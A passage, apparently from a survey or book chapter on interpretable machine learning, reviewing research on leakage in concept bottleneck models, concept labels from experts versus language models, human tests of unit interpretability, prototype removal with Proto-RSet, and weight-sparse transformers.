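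Joint training encourages leakage when λ is small. With λ at 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there, so a unit named "wing color" might depend on something other than the wing.

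*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses one remedy, rounding every concept to yes or no before passing it to f. This removes the information in the exact value, though a pattern of wrong answers could still carry some. Other models are designed to let information bypass the concepts to improve accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that making such models rely on the concepts alone can reduce their accuracy substantially. That drop is worth measuring because it shows how much of the model's accuracy the named concepts fail to explain.

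### Concepts from experts and from language models

Labeling every concept in every image by hand takes a lot of time. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a common shortcut. A language model lists the concepts, a filter removes poor ones, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores how well each image fits each concept. People then don't have to choose the concepts or label the images.

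Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, test only the labeling, since every method in their study uses the same list of concepts. They compare labels from vision-language models with what they call expert annotations, though some of these, such as whether a celebrity is smiling, require little expertise. The quality of the machine labels varied widely. The best model for birds had 97% precision (which falls with false alarms) and 90% recall (which falls with misses), while the best for celebrity faces had 69% and 67%.

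Worse labels did not make the final predictions worse for faces, where the task was to predict the person's recorded gender. Models trained on machine labels scored between 0.95 and 0.99 (1 is perfect), and the one trained on manual labels scored 0.95, although its concepts were much more accurate. Checking only the predictions would not have revealed this difference in the concepts. Leakage was higher with machine labels than with manual labels on the faces but lower on the birds, so manual labels do not prevent it.

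Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use artificial data, which lets them know the right concepts exactly. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types according to a hidden rule about body parts. An ordinary network gets 88% right. The table gives the accuracy of standard bottleneck models before and after someone corrects every concept perfectly:

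| Concepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The seven in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Twelve that annotators might list after seeing examples | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same twelve, labeled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Twelve written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

In the last two rows, true information makes the models less accurate. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own concept values to 0 or 1 and fed them back in. This changed none of the models' answers about the concepts, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had been relying on leakage. Any team can run this test without an expert, and should do so before promising users that they can correct the model.

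The annotators' list has a different problem: it lacks concepts for four of the ten foot shapes, because the training pictures contained only the other six. With every concept corrected, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the rest. Psychiatrists who draw up a list from one clinic's patients could also miss concepts, and correcting the listed ones would not supply those that are missing.

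The table doesn't show that language models choose worse concepts than people do. After correction, the language model's list did better than the annotators' list with CLIP's labels, so much of the harm probably comes from the labeling. The last two rows also use a different kind of bottleneck from the first two. The annotators were simulated, and specialists and a language model did not propose concepts for the same task in either this study or the one by Debole and colleagues.

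The robot example also shows that a constraint that seems sensible can make corrections less useful. Knees lowered the score in the true rule, but the network could not detect them. When the researchers required the weight on knees not to be negative, it became zero, and accuracy before corrections rose. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. A team that expects experts to correct concepts should therefore test its constraints with corrections included.

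The benefit of corrections also depends on who makes them. A language model and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain and the language model's only 11%. The language model was guessing about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

Concepts help most when they cover the whole rule. In the same paper, models check Sudoku boards using one concept for each row, column and block. The standard bottleneck model could handle 80% of the clearly drawn boards by itself with 99% accuracy, compared with 3% for an ordinary network.

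Medical projects have begun to divide the work between clinicians and language models. For *CGSM* (2026), a system that outlines lung lesions, a language model proposed phrases about features such as shape and edge sharpness. Five clinicians rated each phrase from 1 to 10, and the researchers replaced any that averaged below 6. Getting expert approval this way takes little effort, but a high rating for a phrase does not guarantee that the network recognizes the feature it describes. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), radiologists also designed part of the second stage by marking the link between each concept and each disease as strong, weak or absent.

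*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does check a language model's concept values against experts, for three concepts used in a model of acute lung failure. The language model found more than 90% of pneumonia cases, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.71. These figures imply that roughly four in ten of the patients it flagged did not have pneumonia. HACHI, the method used to build the head-injury model, is less exposed to such errors because clinicians can answer its final questions themselves.

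### Comparing networks by their parts

A team that selects among networks can't ask nurses to simulate them. In their 2018 study, Lage and colleagues propose having people simulate a small decision tree that imitates the network near one case. They trained 250 networks to predict the type of forest on a piece of land, varying the size and settings and pushing networks trained together to rely on different inputs. For each case, they then did the following:

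1. They sampled 10,000 artificial cases in the region around it, which its 20 nearest neighbors define.
2. They recorded whether the network gave each of these the same prediction as the original case.
3. They fitted trees of increasing depth until one agreed with the network at least 90% of the time.

If the network predicts nearly the same thing throughout the region, there is nothing to imitate, and the case gets the highest possible score. Suppose that score is 60, 70% of cases get it, and people average 40 on the local trees for the rest. The network then scores 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54. A network can therefore do well mainly because few cases are near its decision boundary, even if those cases are hard to follow.

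The local trees are post hoc explanations and may be wrong about one case in ten even within their region. The ranking of networks also depended on how widely the researchers spread the artificial cases, since one of the three settings they tried produced a clearly different ranking from the other two. The researchers ranked the networks only with computed proxies, so the study does not show that people can pick out the more interpretable network.

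In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested people on single units. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then decided which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers tested at least 84 random units in each of nine image classifiers and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

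People were right about 80% of the time for every network. Networks were no easier to interpret when they were larger or when they were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier. The largest of the nine had 89 million parameters, which is small by current standards, but the results give no reason to expect even larger networks to be easier to interpret.

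The 80% is also too high as a measure of how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme examples available. With slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. When the 18 example images were artificial ones generated to show what the unit responds to, accuracy fell almost to chance.

This test is not yet very useful for choosing among networks. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and the nine networks tested barely differed in interpretability. Their classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, so a team choosing among them could take the most accurate one. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to design networks to be interpretable.

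### Rejecting prototypes

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) combines the two routes. It starts with a type of network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are patches from training images. The network might assign a bird to a certain species because its head resembles one prototype and its wing another. People can easily see if a prototype shows a branch instead of a bird, but correcting the problem has usually meant retraining the network, which can take days.

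The Proto-RSet method keeps the prototypes and the image-processing layers fixed and varies only the weight of each prototype. The good models then form approximately an ellipsoid, as good GAMs do. To remove a prototype, the program searches the ellipsoid for a model that gives it a weight of zero, and the other weights may have to change to compensate. In one example from the paper, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If no such model exists, the program reports that the prototype can't be removed.

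Computing the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 trained networks, and each removal took at most a few seconds. To test the method with users, the researchers added colored squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species, so that the network learned to recognize squares. They asked 31 lay people to remove every prototype that focused on a square. On average, the participants removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, including 2 minutes of computing, and accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. An earlier method that retrains the network needed 94 minutes of computing for the same removals.

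A colored square is much easier to spot than a misleading medical pattern. The paper's medical example is a classifier of skin lesions. No dermatologist took part, and the researchers themselves identified 10 of its 21 prototypes as duplicates or as not focused on the lesion. They removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet identified the tenth as one that could not be removed, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

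Donnelly and colleagues treat the tenth prototype as a success because the tool prevented a harmful change. But the prototype seemed misleading, and a misleading pattern can improve accuracy on the data at hand, as with the asthma effect in the pneumonia model. A dermatologist might reasonably refuse to use a classifier that depends on it. The tool's result also applies only to models with these prototypes. Proto-RSet can draw new prototypes from the training images and search again, which is a better response to an expert's objection than keeping the old one.

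### Language models with readable parts

Language models are far too large for anyone to review every unit, so some researchers train them to have fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

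They measured interpretability by the size of the circuit that performs a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit, and counted the remaining connections. They took the geometric mean over the tasks, so two circuits with 10 and 40 connections would average 20. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

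The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. For a task about nested lists, Gao and colleagues found that the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Predicting a new failure is stronger evidence of understanding than a small number of connections, which they call only a proxy.

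Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have not yet been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think the approach is unlikely ever to produce a leading model. Interpreting each of three circuits took a researcher about a day.

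No outside domain experts helped design these models. The researchers chose the constraint and the tasks, and training determined which concepts appeared. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This makes the models easier to inspect, but it still doesn't let a psychiatrist influence what they learn.

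Concept-based language models could in principle give experts that say. *From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should choose a model's concepts as deliberately as its other basic components. In practice, the concepts need not come from people. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learn a fixed vocabulary of internal features without human labels, and people can interpret many of these features only after training.

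*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents the largest attempt so far, Steerling, a concept bottleneck model with more than 100,000 concepts. Its developers aim for millions. A specialist who spent one minute on each concept would need about 1,700 hours to review 100,000. A hospital could ask its psychiatrists to check only the few hundred concepts that matter most for its own notes. It could use the rounding test on those concepts to see whether the model relies on more information than their names suggest.
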